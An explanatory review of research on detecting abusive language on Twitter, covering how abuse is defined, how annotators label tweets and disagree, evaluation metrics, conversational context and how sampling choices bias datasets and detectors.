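# Detecting Abusive Language on Twitter: Definitions, Labels, Annotator Disagreement and Context

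## What an abuse detector for Twitter does

An abuse detector for Twitter is a program that labels tweets, usually as "abusive" or "not abusive" but sometimes with a finer category. Abusive language includes insults, harassment, threats and hate speech. Hate speech is abusive language that attacks people because of a protected attribute such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Twitter became X in July 2023, but most of the research predates the change. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) noted that researchers on abusive language had drawn on Twitter more than on any other source of data.

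A Twitter user was about to ring someone who had ignored an email, planned to ask that person whether they were "fucking handling it, or fucking ignoring it", and wanted to be wished luck. The reply "I'm fucking hanging up now", followed by a "\*click\*", jokingly plays the person being called. Read alone, it looks like somebody angrily ending a phone call. The exchange comes from *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, for which Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had people label the same tweets with and without the tweets before them. A detector trained on data in which swearing and abuse go together will probably flag the reply, and if it receives only the reply, it has little other evidence to use. Much of the research is about whether a detector recognises abuse or only the words that often accompany it.

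### The parts of a Twitter conversation

A tweet, which X now calls a post, can contain text, photos, a GIF or video. The usual limit is 280 characters, though paying subscribers can write up to 25,000, according to X's *About different types of posts*. A reply responds to another person's tweet and appears in that person's notifications. A quote tweet republishes someone else's tweet with an added comment. A hostile reply mainly reaches the person attacked and people already near the conversation, while a hostile quote tweet exposes that person to all the writer's followers.

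Replies can receive replies, so a conversation forms a tree with the opening tweet at its root. Every tweet in the tree carries the opening tweet's ID, according to X's developer documentation, *Conversation ID*. X's sample data shows that each reply's record also includes the ID of the tweet it answers. A researcher can use these two fields to trace any reply back to the opening tweet.

The target tweet is the one that needs a label, and the parent tweet is the one it replies to. The conversational context is whatever earlier part of the conversation a person or program can see, which may be the parent tweet, the opening tweet, or everything before the target tweet. In its help pages, X defines a "thread" as a string of connected posts by one person, but in its developer documentation it uses the word for the whole conversation, including everyone's replies. Researchers generally mean the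 whole conversation or one branch of it.

The context that a researcher downloads months later can differ from what the people in the conversation saw. X groups replies by sub-conversation and ranks them, so people may not read them in the order they arrived. Tweets deleted in the meantime are missing, and Menini and colleagues warn that the tweets they retrieved from before a target tweet do not always form a coherent exchange.

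### From a definition to a tested classifier

Researchers have typically treated abuse detection as supervised classification, according to *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020). People label a collection of tweets, and a program adjusts itself to match their labels as closely as it can. In an early and widely used example, *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues set out to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive.

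The researchers defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or that aims to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. They took a list of terms from Hatebase, a website where internet users record hate speech vocabulary, found 33,458 Twitter users who had used those terms, and collected 85.4 million of their tweets. They then drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three paid annotators labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The majority label, the one most of a tweet's annotators chose, became its official label. That left 24,802 labelled tweets, of which only 5% were labelled hate speech and 76% offensive.

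To build the classifier, Davidson and colleagues then converted each tweet into numbers representing its words and short word sequences, its parts of speech, how readable and how positive it was, and how many hashtags and links it had. These are all surface features, meaning properties of the tweet's own text. Their model, a logistic regression, gives every feature a weight for each category, adds up the weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. Training finds weights that reproduce the annotators' labels. Later detectors mostly start from a neural network already trained on a large amount of general text, and likewise adjust its weights to reproduce the labels on tweets.

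The last step is to test the detector on tweets it was not trained on, since a model can score well on familiar examples by memorising them. Menini and colleagues trained on 80% of their tweets, used 10% to choose settings (the validation set) and 10% to test, then repeated the procedure with three random splits and averaged the results. Davidson and colleagues also held out 10% while comparing models, but they trained the final version on the entire dataset and used it to label every tweet. If their published scores come from that version, they are probably somewhat too high.

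Large language models have shortened the sequence by removing the need to label thousands of training tweets. In X's developer guide *Manage replies in realtime*, the definition is a policy written in plain English. The developer's program sends the policy, the reply and the post it answers to the language model Grok, which returns a verdict and a confidence score. Someone still has to write the policy, and X advises developers to run the system on real replies without hiding any, compare its verdicts with what the user would have done, and revise the policy until the two agree.

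### Precision, recall and F1

A detector produces a false positive when it flags a harmless tweet and a false negative when it lets an abusive one through. The classifier built by Davidson and colleagues made both errors. It wrongly flagged a tweet whose author wrote "As a gay man it's awesome to see an openly queer actor" in a leading role. That tweet contains words that often occur in abuse. The classifier also labeled as inoffensive a tweet that contains no slur or swear word but declares that anyone who is not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States.

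Two measures count these errors separately:

- Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are abusive: true positives divided by all positives, true and false.
- Recall is the share of abusive tweets that the detector flags: true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives.

In practice, the tweets that "really are abusive" are the ones labeled abusive in the test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious case.

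Davidson and colleagues' classifier detected hate speech with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. Of every 1,000 tweets in their data, about 50 were hate speech, and the classifier found roughly 31 of them. It also put the hate label on about 5% of the 760 offensive tweets and 2% of the 166 harmless ones, some 41 false positives in all. More than half of its hate labels were therefore wrong, even though it mislabeled only a small share of the tweets that were not hate speech. When the base rate of abuse (its share of all the tweets) is low, even a modest error rate among the other tweets is enough to produce more false positives than correct detections.

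Because few tweets are abusive, accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is also close to useless. For comparison, Menini and colleagues include a majority-class baseline, which labels every tweet as not abusive. In their version of the data with conversational context, annotators marked 800 of 8,018 tweets as abusive, so the baseline is right 90% of the time even though it detects no abuse. Its scores by class are as follows.

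| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not abusive | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Abusive | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Macro average | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.474 |

The baseline never flags anything, so its precision on abuse is undefined and by convention counts as zero. Macro-averaged F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, so the small abusive class counts as much as the large harmless one. On this measure the baseline scores 0.474, despite its 90% accuracy. That score can still be mistaken for partial success by someone who does not know that a detector can get it by flagging nothing, so it is better to read the abusive class's row first.

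Some published averages hide poor performance on hate speech. Davidson and colleagues report an overall F1 of 0.90 for a classifier that scored only 0.51 on that class. The overall figure cannot be a macro average, because even perfect scores on the other two classes would bring the macro average to only 0.84. It must give more weight to the larger classes, above all the offensive tweets, which made up three quarters of the data.

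### Who uses detectors, and what their mistakes cost

Platforms need abuse detectors because of volume. Users filed about 224 million reports of rule-breaking with X in the first half of 2024, Digiday reported, and 36% of them concerned abuse and harassment. X trains its abuse model on violations it has already detected, according to its *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024. Depending on how accurate the model has been, X either sends what it flags to human reviewers or acts automatically. Before launching an automated rule, X has reviewers check a sample of its output item by item. This check can reveal false positives, but it may not reveal kinds of abuse that X has never caught, since they would be missing from both the training data and the flagged tweets.

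Publishers and researchers have often relied on Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for "toxicity". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment systems. They found 241 papers that used or studied it, 50 of which used it to measure online discourse at scale. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

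A false negative affects the person attacked, because the abuse stays up. Hartmann and colleagues list the wider harms of online abuse as damage to mental health, the silencing of marginalised people and violence against them. A false positive affects the writer, who may lose a reply or an account over a joke between friends or a word that their own community uses without malice. In a study, the same errors distort the findings. Davidson and colleagues point out that labelling quoted rap lyrics as hate speech makes hate speech look more common than it is.

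Most detectors produce a score, and whoever runs them chooses the threshold above which a tweet counts as abusive. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. In its guide to hiding replies, X recommends a high threshold (0.9 in the worked example), arguing that leaving a reply visible for a moment does little harm, whereas hiding one by mistake can silence a legitimate voice. That seems right for rudeness under a brand's post, where a person can review the doubtful cases later. The argument is much less convincing for a threat, or for the hundredth insult sent to the same person that day.

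Outsiders cannot easily establish how often platforms make moderation mistakes. X granted 450 of the 4,351 appeals (about 10%) it received in the EU in 2025 under its policy on violent and hateful entities, according to its *TERREG Report 2025*. This figure excludes decisions that nobody appealed and abuse that X never removed, and the policy is aimed more at violent organisations than at everyday abuse. Platforms' official data can also be missing or late. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that X sent almost no records to the EU's database of moderation decisions for the first 56 days of the second half of 2025, and that its median delay over the half-year was 30.9 days.

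### Validity

Precision, recall and F1 compare a detector's output with a set of labels. They cannot by themselves establish validity, the degree to which a label or score measures the abuse it is supposed to measure. Suppose annotators saw "I'm fucking hanging up now" without its parent tweet and marked it abusive. A detector would then be scored as correct for flagging the tweet and wrong for recognising it as a joke. On such a test set, a higher F1 would partly reflect how closely the detector reproduces the annotators' mistake.

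Hartmann and colleagues argue that a good score on a test set labelled for something other than toxicity, such as hate speech, shows that Perspective tracks that other thing. They also argue that toxicity labels usually come from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data, so agreement with them shows only that Perspective follows that scheme. The choice of construct also matters in practice. When Perspective's scores were compared with human judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, their F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold.

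Some researchers look for evidence beyond the test score. *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020) trained a classifier on tweets from two organised groups, one associated with hate speech and the other with opposing it. The researchers acknowledged that group membership was only a proxy for what a given tweet said, so they read through tweets the classifier had labelled and then asked crowdworkers to judge a sample. The classifier's hate scores correlated with the human judgements at 0.94. This strongly supports its ranking of tweets from less to more hateful, but a correlation does not establish the score at which a tweet counts as hate speech.

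Another way to check a detector is to change a detail that should not affect its verdict. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a suite of short test cases, and filled each with the names of seven groups. They gave the sentences to four current language models. Every model scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy (the average of recall on hateful and on harmless cases) across the full suite, which would normally be accepted as validation. Yet two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' explanations suggest that they defined hate speech differently when the target was women. "I really can't stand women like you" was treated as personal dislike, while the same sentence about another group was treated as hate speech.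 HateCheck's sentences are not tweets, and a model's stated reason may not be what drove its verdict, but neither caveat changes the measured difference in verdicts. The gap remained when Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions.

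## Choosing a definition of abuse

An annotator's label depends on how the researcher defines abuse, and these definitions vary widely. One team, labelling messages for cyberbullying, classed racist and sexist remarks as a kind of insult, while another classed similar remarks as hate speech or derogatory language. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, point out that some messages count as hate speech in one dataset but as merely derogatory or offensive under the guidelines of two others. If a researcher trains a detector on the first dataset and tests it on one of the others, some of its apparent errors will come from differences between the guidelines.

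Most projects do not write their own definition. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages, with about half of the datasets drawn from Twitter. They found a definition taken from earlier work in 71 (53%), a new one in 41 (30%) and none in 23 (17%). Borrowing a definition makes datasets easier to compare, but it brings in choices that someone else made for another purpose. Of the reported definitions, 60% named a basis for hate (such as an identity or group membership), 47% divided hate into subtypes, and only 36% referred to intent.

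### Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria

One of the most detailed early attempts was a checklist. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, wanted annotators to catch racism and sexism that contained no slur, and used the list to label 16,914 tweets as racist, sexist or neither. By their criteria, a tweet is offensive if it:

1. uses a racial or sexist slur
2. attacks a minority
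3. tries to silence a minority
4. criticises a minority "without a well founded argument"
5. promotes hate speech or violent crime without directly using it
6. criticises a minority by means of a straw man argument
7. blatantly misrepresents the truth, or distorts views of a minority with unfounded claims
8. supports a "problematic" hashtag, such as #BanIslam
9. negatively stereotypes a minority
10. defends xenophobia or sexism
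11. comes from an account with an offensive screen name, if the tweet is also ambiguous at best and its topic meets another criterion.

Waseem and Hovy drew part of their list from critical race theory. They started with the everyday privileges that Peggy McIntosh had described white people as enjoying, such as safety and a ready audience, and listed ways of denying those privileges. Silencing a minority, for example, denies its members the privilege of being heard. Waseem and Hovy write that the rest of the list came from "common sense".

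Only the first criterion is close to something a program could check against a list of words, and it makes no exception for a person who quotes a slur to report it. The others depend on judgement to varying degrees. For the fourth, an annotator has to decide whether a tweet criticises a minority, and then whether its argument is well founded. One tweet that Waseem and Hovy offer as perfectly innocuous concedes that "there are issues" but objects that banning Muslims from entering would solve nothing. A strict annotator could say that the concession criticises Muslims and gives no argument. That would be a perverse reading of a tweet that opposes the ban, but the criterion's wording allows it, so annotators have to use good sense to rule it out. Twitter's limit was 140 characters at the time, so hardly any criticism could have come with a well-founded argument.

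The criterion on hashtags has a similar weakness, which Waseem and Hovy acknowledge. They define a problematic hashtag as one that meets at least one of the other criteria, so an annotator who is unsure about a hashtag has to go back to the rest of the list. For example, one annotator may read "notallmen", one of their search terms, as a defence of sexism, while another reads it as a complaint about a generalisation, and the list gives no way to decide between them.

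An outside annotator, a student of gender studies, reviewed the labels, and 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism. One tweet told Kat, a contestant on an Australian cooking show, that everyone else had "fought hard too". Waseem and Hovy had marked it as sexist because it singled out a woman, but the reviewer thought it was about how hard the contestants had worked. The wording of the criteria may partly explain the disagreements. Six criteria protect "a minority", although women are not a numerical minority, and only the first and tenth mention sexism by name.

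### Seven labels that annotators could not keep apart

In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) chose which categories to keep based on how annotators used them. Before paying for labels on 80,000 tweets, they collected the categories that earlier researchers had used and tested whether crowdworkers could tell them apart. The seven labels were offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal.

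The definitions overlapped from the start. Offensive language was profane or very rude language meant to insult a person or group. Abusive language was very rude or hurtful language "using profanity" that could degrade someone or something, or show intense emotion. Hate speech had to concern an attribute such as race, religion or gender. Aggressive behaviour was angry and often violent, and was intended to cause damage or unpleasantness. Cyberbullying used force, threats or coercion and was typically repeated.

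In the first round, five people judged each of 300 tweets, which included extra tweets likely to be abusive. They chose between normal, spam and inappropriate, and those who chose inappropriate could then choose one or more of the five remaining labels. Agreement looked good, but 68% of the judgements were normal or spam, so it was little evidence that people agreed on the other labels. Founta and colleagues then took the 88 tweets that annotators had clearly marked inappropriate and collected at least 10 judgements on each, usually about 20. People disagreed about most of these tweets.

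The researchers counted each label's votes on every tweet, then correlated the counts for pairs of labels to see which labels people were confusing. The table gives some of the results for the 88 tweets. An asterisk marks a correlation statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Pair of labels | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive and abusive | 0.32* | 0.41* | 0.74 |
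| Abusive and hateful | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Offensive and aggressive | 0.06 | 0.25* | 0.48 |
| Abusive and aggressive | 0.01 | 0.27* | 0.45 |

The cosine similarity of two labels is Σ*ab* ÷ √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²), where *a* and *b* are their vote counts on each tweet. Pearson correlation uses the same formula after subtracting each label's average count, and Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Without the subtraction, two popular labels that each get a few votes on nearly every tweet will have a high cosine similarity, even if tweets with more votes for one don't tend to have more for the other. A high correlation is therefore better evidence than a high cosine similarity that annotators were treating two labels as the same thing.

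Founta and colleagues dropped the label "cyberbullying" because annotators rarely chose it and it never won a majority. More fundamentally, bullying is typically repeated, which an annotator cannot see from a single tweet. They merged "offensive" and "aggressive" into "abusive", the most popular of the three and the one most closely related to both of the others. They kept "hateful" separate, although annotators often confused it with other labels, because its votes did not correlate significantly with those for any other label and its definition specified which groups it concerned.

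The table supports merging offensive with abusive, but the case for adding aggressive is weaker. On the 88 tweets, aggressive had almost no Pearson correlation with abusive, although the rank correlation was significant and the first round had also found a modest link. By cosine similarity, hateful was closer to abusive than aggressive was. The decision to merge aggressive but keep hateful separate therefore rested partly on what the researchers thought the categories meant, which seems reasonable.

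### Whether merging makes labels more valid

Five people again judged each of the 300 tweets, this time with four labels left (abusive, hateful, normal and spam). At least four of the five agreed on almost 70% of the tweets. Founta and colleagues call this a vast improvement and acknowledge that the simpler task contributed a lot to it. The result is best compared with the first round, because the second left out all the easy tweets.

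Agreement would have risen even if the merged labels had described quite different things. If one annotator labels a tweet offensive, another abusive and a third aggressive, they disagree completely. Merging the three labels into "abusive" makes them unanimous, though nobody has changed their mind about the tweet. Merging labels can never turn agreement into disagreement, so higher agreement after a merger is not evidence of validity.

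Founta and colleagues also tried each of the three words as the name of the merged category and got similar results. This is somewhat better evidence that the distinctions existed mainly in the instructions. But annotators who had only one category for non-hateful abuse would probably have used it for all such abuse, whatever it was called.

Whether the merger helps depends on what the detector is for. It does little harm if the goal is to hide rude replies, but a lot if the goal is to find threats, because a violent outburst and a vulgar insult now have the same label. The original definition of abusive language is also a problem because it required profanity and could include very rude language that merely showed intense emotion. "I'm fucking hanging up now", the joke from the previous section, comes close to fitting it. If the annotators used the same wording to label the 80,000 tweets,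 a detector that learned to find swearing on that dataset was partly learning what the label meant.

### The dimensions on which definitions differ

Waseem and colleagues tried to organise the competing categories by reducing them to two questions: whether the abuse is directed at a particular person or entity or generalised to a group, and whether it is explicit or implicit. They took their examples from earlier studies.

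| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "Go kill yourself" | "you're intelligence is so breathtaking!!!!!!" |
| Generalised | A call to fire missiles at Tel Aviv and kill gay people there | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

The compliment was a sarcastic response to a beauty pageant contestant's poor answer. Without that background, it looks like misspelled praise. Some implicit abuse uses code words. Members of some forums wrote "skypes" and "Google" in place of slurs for Jewish and Black people, so a word list would either miss the abuse or flag discussions of software. The typology is useful mainly because it separates tasks that need different evidence. It sorts individual tweets more neatly than kinds of abuse. *Tackling Online Abuse* (2019) describes sexism as typically generalised and implicit, yet the disputed comment to Kat addressed one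 woman by name.

Researchers also disagree about what "explicit" means. Waseem and colleagues call language explicit when it is unambiguous in its *potential* to be abusive, and they note that people use slurs colloquially and that victims of abuse use them too. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) defines explicit abuse as abuse that leaves no doubt about its harmful *intent*. A slur between friends meets the first definition but not the second. The first definition is much easier to apply to an isolated tweet, but a project that uses it and treats everything explicit as abuse will get false positives.

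The mix of explicit and implicit abuse can differ greatly between datasets that look alike. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) compared two collections with much the same COVID-19 vocabulary. The researchers called an abusive message explicit if its profanity, insults or rudeness would reveal the abuse to someone who knew nothing about the pandemic. By this definition, 85% of the abusive messages in one dataset were explicit, compared with 8% of those they checked in the other. Recognising swear words would therefore catch much of the abuse in the first dataset but very little in the second, where a typical message insisted that the disease was "wuhanvirus".

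A definition can also require an attack on a protected group. This usually gives annotators something to look for in the text, but it excludes cruelty unrelated to identity. A hundred messages calling someone worthless contain no hate speech under such a definition. Definitions based on repetition can capture that campaign, but only if annotators see all or many of the messages. Waseem and colleagues report 93% agreement in work on cyberbullying and kappa values of about 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech. They think agreement on cyberbullying may be high because annotators can identify a victim. The two results are closer than they look, because only kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

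Intent and harm are harder for annotators to establish because neither is in the tweet. Davidson and colleagues included intent in their definition of hate speech, so their annotators had to infer what a stranger meant. Founta and colleagues' definition of aggressive behaviour required that its recipients perceive it as derogatory, harmful or unwanted, which a third party can only guess. A project that defines abuse by harm should ideally ask the people attacked, because onlookers' labels measure only what onlookers expect to be harmful.

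### Platform rules and the law

A platform also has to be able to enforce its definition as a rule. Under X's current rules on hateful conduct, users may not attack people on the basis of age, caste, disability, serious disease, race, ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation, gender, gender identity or sexual orientation. Founta and colleagues' definition gave a shorter list, without age, caste or disease, but included it only as a set of examples. An annotator following that definition might reasonably not mark an attack on old people as hateful, although X's rule plainly covers such an attack.

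In its *California Terms of Service Report* for the last quarter of 2023, X stated that its terms defined neither "hate speech" nor "racism". A federal court later stopped California from enforcing the requirement to make such statements, and X left the section containing them out of its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025).

X's separate policy on attacks against individuals, *Abuse and Harassment* (2024), prohibits malicious, unreciprocated targeting, such as sending many posts in a short time or tagging someone in malicious content. X says it will act on insults, though not on every insulting term, and it makes exceptions for friends who consent to rough language and for people who quote abuse to condemn it. Most of these rules depend on facts outside the post. According to X's *Our approach to policy development and enforcement philosophy*, the company may also consider whether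 the report came from the person attacked or a bystander, and whether the poster has broken the rules before. An annotator who sees only a single tweet therefore cannot apply this policy.

Definitions of abuse can diverge widely on criticism of a religion. Waseem and Hovy give "Time to confront the cult of hatred and murder #Islam" as an example of racist discourse built from ordinary words. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, defines hateful conduct as direct attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions". X also commits not to act on criticism of institutions, practices and ideas. Under these policies, one moderator could leave the tweet up as an attack on Islam, while another could remove it because "cult" describes Muslims as much as their beliefs. A detector trained on Waseem and Hovy's labels would apply a broader rule than either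 company's.

Platform rules also change. 9to5Mac's *X deadnaming and misgendering policy reinstated* reports that X quietly removed its rule against deliberately using a transgender person's former name or wrong pronouns, then restored it the following year. The restored rule applies only where local law requires it, and only after X hears from the person concerned. The same tweet could therefore break the rules one year and comply with them the next, and whether it broke them after that could depend on the country. A dataset described as following "Twitter's policy" needs to give the date of the policy used.

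The legal definition is narrower still. The European Commission describes illegal hate speech as public incitement to violence or hatred, which excludes much of the stereotyping and unfair criticism that Waseem and Hovy would count. In its risk assessment for the EU, X (2025) explained that its automated tools enforce only its own rules. When a user reports a post as illegal, X first checks it against those rules and, if they do not require removal, then checks it against the law the user named. Because these definitions differ, a researcher who counts the tweets flagged by a hate speech detector has not estimated how many are illegal, even if the detector makes no mistakes by its own definition.

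### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

After choosing a definition, a team has to decide whether annotators should set aside their own opinions and apply it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen et al., 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one fixed standard, from descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own judgement. A platform that wants to enforce a policy needs prescriptive annotation, while a researcher studying how opinions of a tweet differ between groups needs descriptive annotation, because a fixed standard would hide those differences.

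In prescriptive work, two conflicting labels mean that an annotator misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and researchers can fix either problem. In descriptive work, they may reflect a real difference of opinion or one annotator's mistake, and it is hard to tell which. Representing a population's opinions also requires many annotators. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected judgements from 641 annotators, but on only 15 examples.

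To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 crowdworkers label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The tweets came from Davidson and colleagues' data, where the original annotators had split two to one on each of them. One group answered whether they personally felt that the post was hateful. Their average agreement was 74%, with a kappa of 0.20. Another group received detailed guidelines and an instruction to disregard their feelings, and reached 94%, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, but received only a short definition, which covered posts that are abusive and aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. They agreed 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15.

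The short definition therefore had no measurable effect on agreement. This makes the findings of Wang and colleagues' survey look worse, since annotators may still follow their own opinions even when a dataset comes with a definition. Röttger and colleagues judge that Waseem and Hovy's dataset and Davidson and colleagues' dataset fit neither approach clearly, because both gave annotators criteria but left important terms to personal judgement. They place Founta and colleagues' dataset nearer the prescriptive end. The experiment used only disputed tweets, so detailed guidelines would probably raise agreement by less on an ordinary sample. Waseem and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which detailed guidelines did not make non-experts more reliable. Presumably, length alone is not enough, and guidelines have to answer the questions annotators have about the tweets. X has moved in this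 direction by having its human moderators answer a fixed series of questions about a post before they reach a decision.

One objection to a fixed definition is that it can make one group's values look like a neutral standard. Wang and colleagues develop this objection from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of an ideal type, a deliberately simplified concept that helps an observer make sense of something complicated. What goes into the concept depends on the observer's point of view. For instance, a definition built around slurs will miss antisemitic conspiracy theories that rely on coded language. Annotators who apply that definition perfectly will all miss these theories and still have a high kappa, because they agree with each other.

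Röttger and colleagues give a partial answer, which is that written guidelines let others read and dispute the chosen belief. A majority vote among anonymous crowdworkers also reflects particular values but leaves them unstated. Waseem and Hovy do well by this standard because readers who reject their premises can see exactly which criteria follow from them. But publishing guidelines does not settle who gets to write them, and Röttger and colleagues accept that the process can disregard marginalised people if it does not include them. With descriptive annotation, the same problem arises in choosing annotators. A project can reasonably respond by publishing the full guidelines, explaining who wrote them and for what use, and reporting which tweets the guidelines did not settle.

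### One tweet under three definitions

Take an invented tweet: "Women commentating on men's football is fucking unbearable. Get them off my telly."

Under Waseem and Hovy's criteria, the tweet is offensive and would be labelled sexist. If the annotator counts women as a minority, it meets the fourth criterion because it criticises them without an argument, and arguably the third because it calls for them to be taken off the air.

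Under Founta and colleagues' definitions, the tweet could be labeled abusive because it is very rude and uses profanity, or hateful because it appears to insult women on the basis of gender. Each tweet gets only one label, so the result would depend on which feature most of the five annotators considered more important.

It is almost certainly not illegal hate speech under the European Commission's description, because the writer does not call for violence and wanting different commentators is far from inciting hatred of women.

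Without the word "fucking", the tweet would still be sexist under Waseem and Hovy's criteria and lawful under the Commission's description. But it would no longer fit Founta and colleagues' definition of "abusive", which requires profanity, so their annotators would have to choose between "hateful" and "normal".

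## Choosing which tweets to label

Abuse is so rare that annotators who label random tweets spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated that 0.29% of tweets on one day in 2022 were hateful. At that rate, a researcher would need to label about 430,000 random tweets to find as many hateful ones as Davidson and colleagues had (about 1,240). With three annotators per tweet, that would take about 1.3 million judgements. Most researchers therefore use search terms to find abusive tweets. But choosing the terms means partly deciding in advance what abuse looks like, and a detector trained on the results may learn the search terms instead of the abuse.

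### Keyword and lexicon searches

Waseem and Hovy first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and other terms relating to minorities, and noted which words and accounts often appeared alongside hate speech. They settled on 17 search terms. Some were hostile in themselves, but others were ordinary words or topics, such as "immigrant", "gamergate" and "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. They retrieved 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them.

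Waseem and Hovy labelled 32% of these tweets racist or sexist. They chose not to balance the classes because they wanted realistic data, but that share is about a hundred times the rate that Tonneau and colleagues found, even allowing for a broader definition. They count it as an advantage that their search terms also bring in harmless tweets, because a detector trained on both racist and innocuous tweets containing "muslims" can learn that the word alone doesn't make a tweet racist. This works only if each word appears in enough harmless tweets.

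Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, found that about 13.6% of the sexist tweets in the data carried the cooking show's hashtag or handle. In Waseem and Hovy's own classifier, the character sequences most indicative of sexism included "girl", "bitc" and "kat". The last presumably comes from Kat, the contestant in the disputed tweet, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise tweets about one television programme.

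The range of users was even narrower than the range of topics. Nine users wrote all 1,972 racist tweets, and Klubička and Fernández found when they downloaded the data that one of them had written 1,927. Two other users had written 1,320 and 964 of the sexist tweets. Most of the "racist" tweets attacked Islam, so a detector trained on them learns mainly how one anti-Muslim account wrote. Klubička and Fernández also found the retweet marker "RT" in about 30% of the hateful tweets. Some of these users were repeating a hateful message to challenge it, but their tweets received the same label as the original message.

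A lexicon search uses a long list of terms that other people have compiled. The Hatebase list that Davidson and colleagues used included words such as "charlie" and "bird" that are rarely hateful on Twitter. This helps explain why only 5% of their tweets received the hate speech label. Annotators unanimously chose that label for 1.3% of the tweets, or about 320.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a smaller, more precise list to anyone who has to use a lexicon. It would waste fewer labels but miss more of the hatred that people express in other words. They also advise researchers to look for hateful training examples that do not depend on particular keywords, which is harder with a shorter list.

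### Random samples, with and without a boost

Founta and colleagues started with a random sample and then added tweets that were likely to be abusive, a method they call boosted random sampling. They recorded Twitter's public stream, which supplied 1% of all traffic, for eleven days in 2017 and collected 32 million tweets. They removed spam, tweets in other languages, retweets without new content and tweets with very little text. They then labeled 80,000 tweets, about 70,000 of which were random. The other 10,000 had to contain at least one word from two lists of offensive terms and score below −0.7 on a sentiment scale that runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

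The boost was very effective at finding abuse. Founta and colleagues report that about 4% of the random sample was abusive or hateful, compared with almost half of a mix of 10,000 random and 10,000 boosted tweets. The 4% is probably a share of the whole mix, which would mean that 8% of the random tweets were abusive or hateful. If only 4% were, it is hard to see how abusive and hateful labels could make up 18.5% of all judgements on the 80,000 tweets. Either way, around nine in ten boosted tweets were abusive or hateful.

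This also means that more than half of the abuse in the dataset probably came through a filter that required an offensive word. Abuse without such a word, such as a sarcastic compliment or a politely worded conspiracy theory, could get in only through the random part. A detector trained on the mixture may well learn to treat swearing as a sign of abuse. Researchers who use boosting should record which tweets came from which part, so that they can at least test the detector on the random part alone.

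A representative sample avoids the filter. Tonneau and colleagues drew theirs from a record of all the roughly 375 million public tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, which another team had collected about ten minutes after posting. An earlier dataset from the same record, *HateDay* (2024), excludes retweets and contains 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four countries. For the later study, Tonneau and colleagues drew 30,000 random tweets per language to represent what people post. They drew another 15,000 with a probability proportional to their early likes, replies, retweets and quotes, which makes this sample closer to what people see.

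Annotators supplied 1.6 million labels for 540,000 tweets, which few projects could afford. At the average rate, a random sample of 30,000 tweets contains only about 90 hateful ones, so random sampling is much better suited to testing a detector than to training one. Tweets from a single day may also be unrepresentative, for instance if a terrorist attack or an election changes whom people abuse.

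### Topic bias and author bias

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined how these choices affect a detector by training the same classifier on six datasets, after merging each dataset's labels into "abuse" and "no abuse". They expected lower scores on datasets with more implicit abuse, but Waseem and Hovy's data was an exception. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, compared with 76% in Founta and colleagues' data, yet the classifier reached a macro-averaged F1 of 80.5 (out of 100) on it. On two other datasets that researchers had collected by topic, the classifier reached only about 71.

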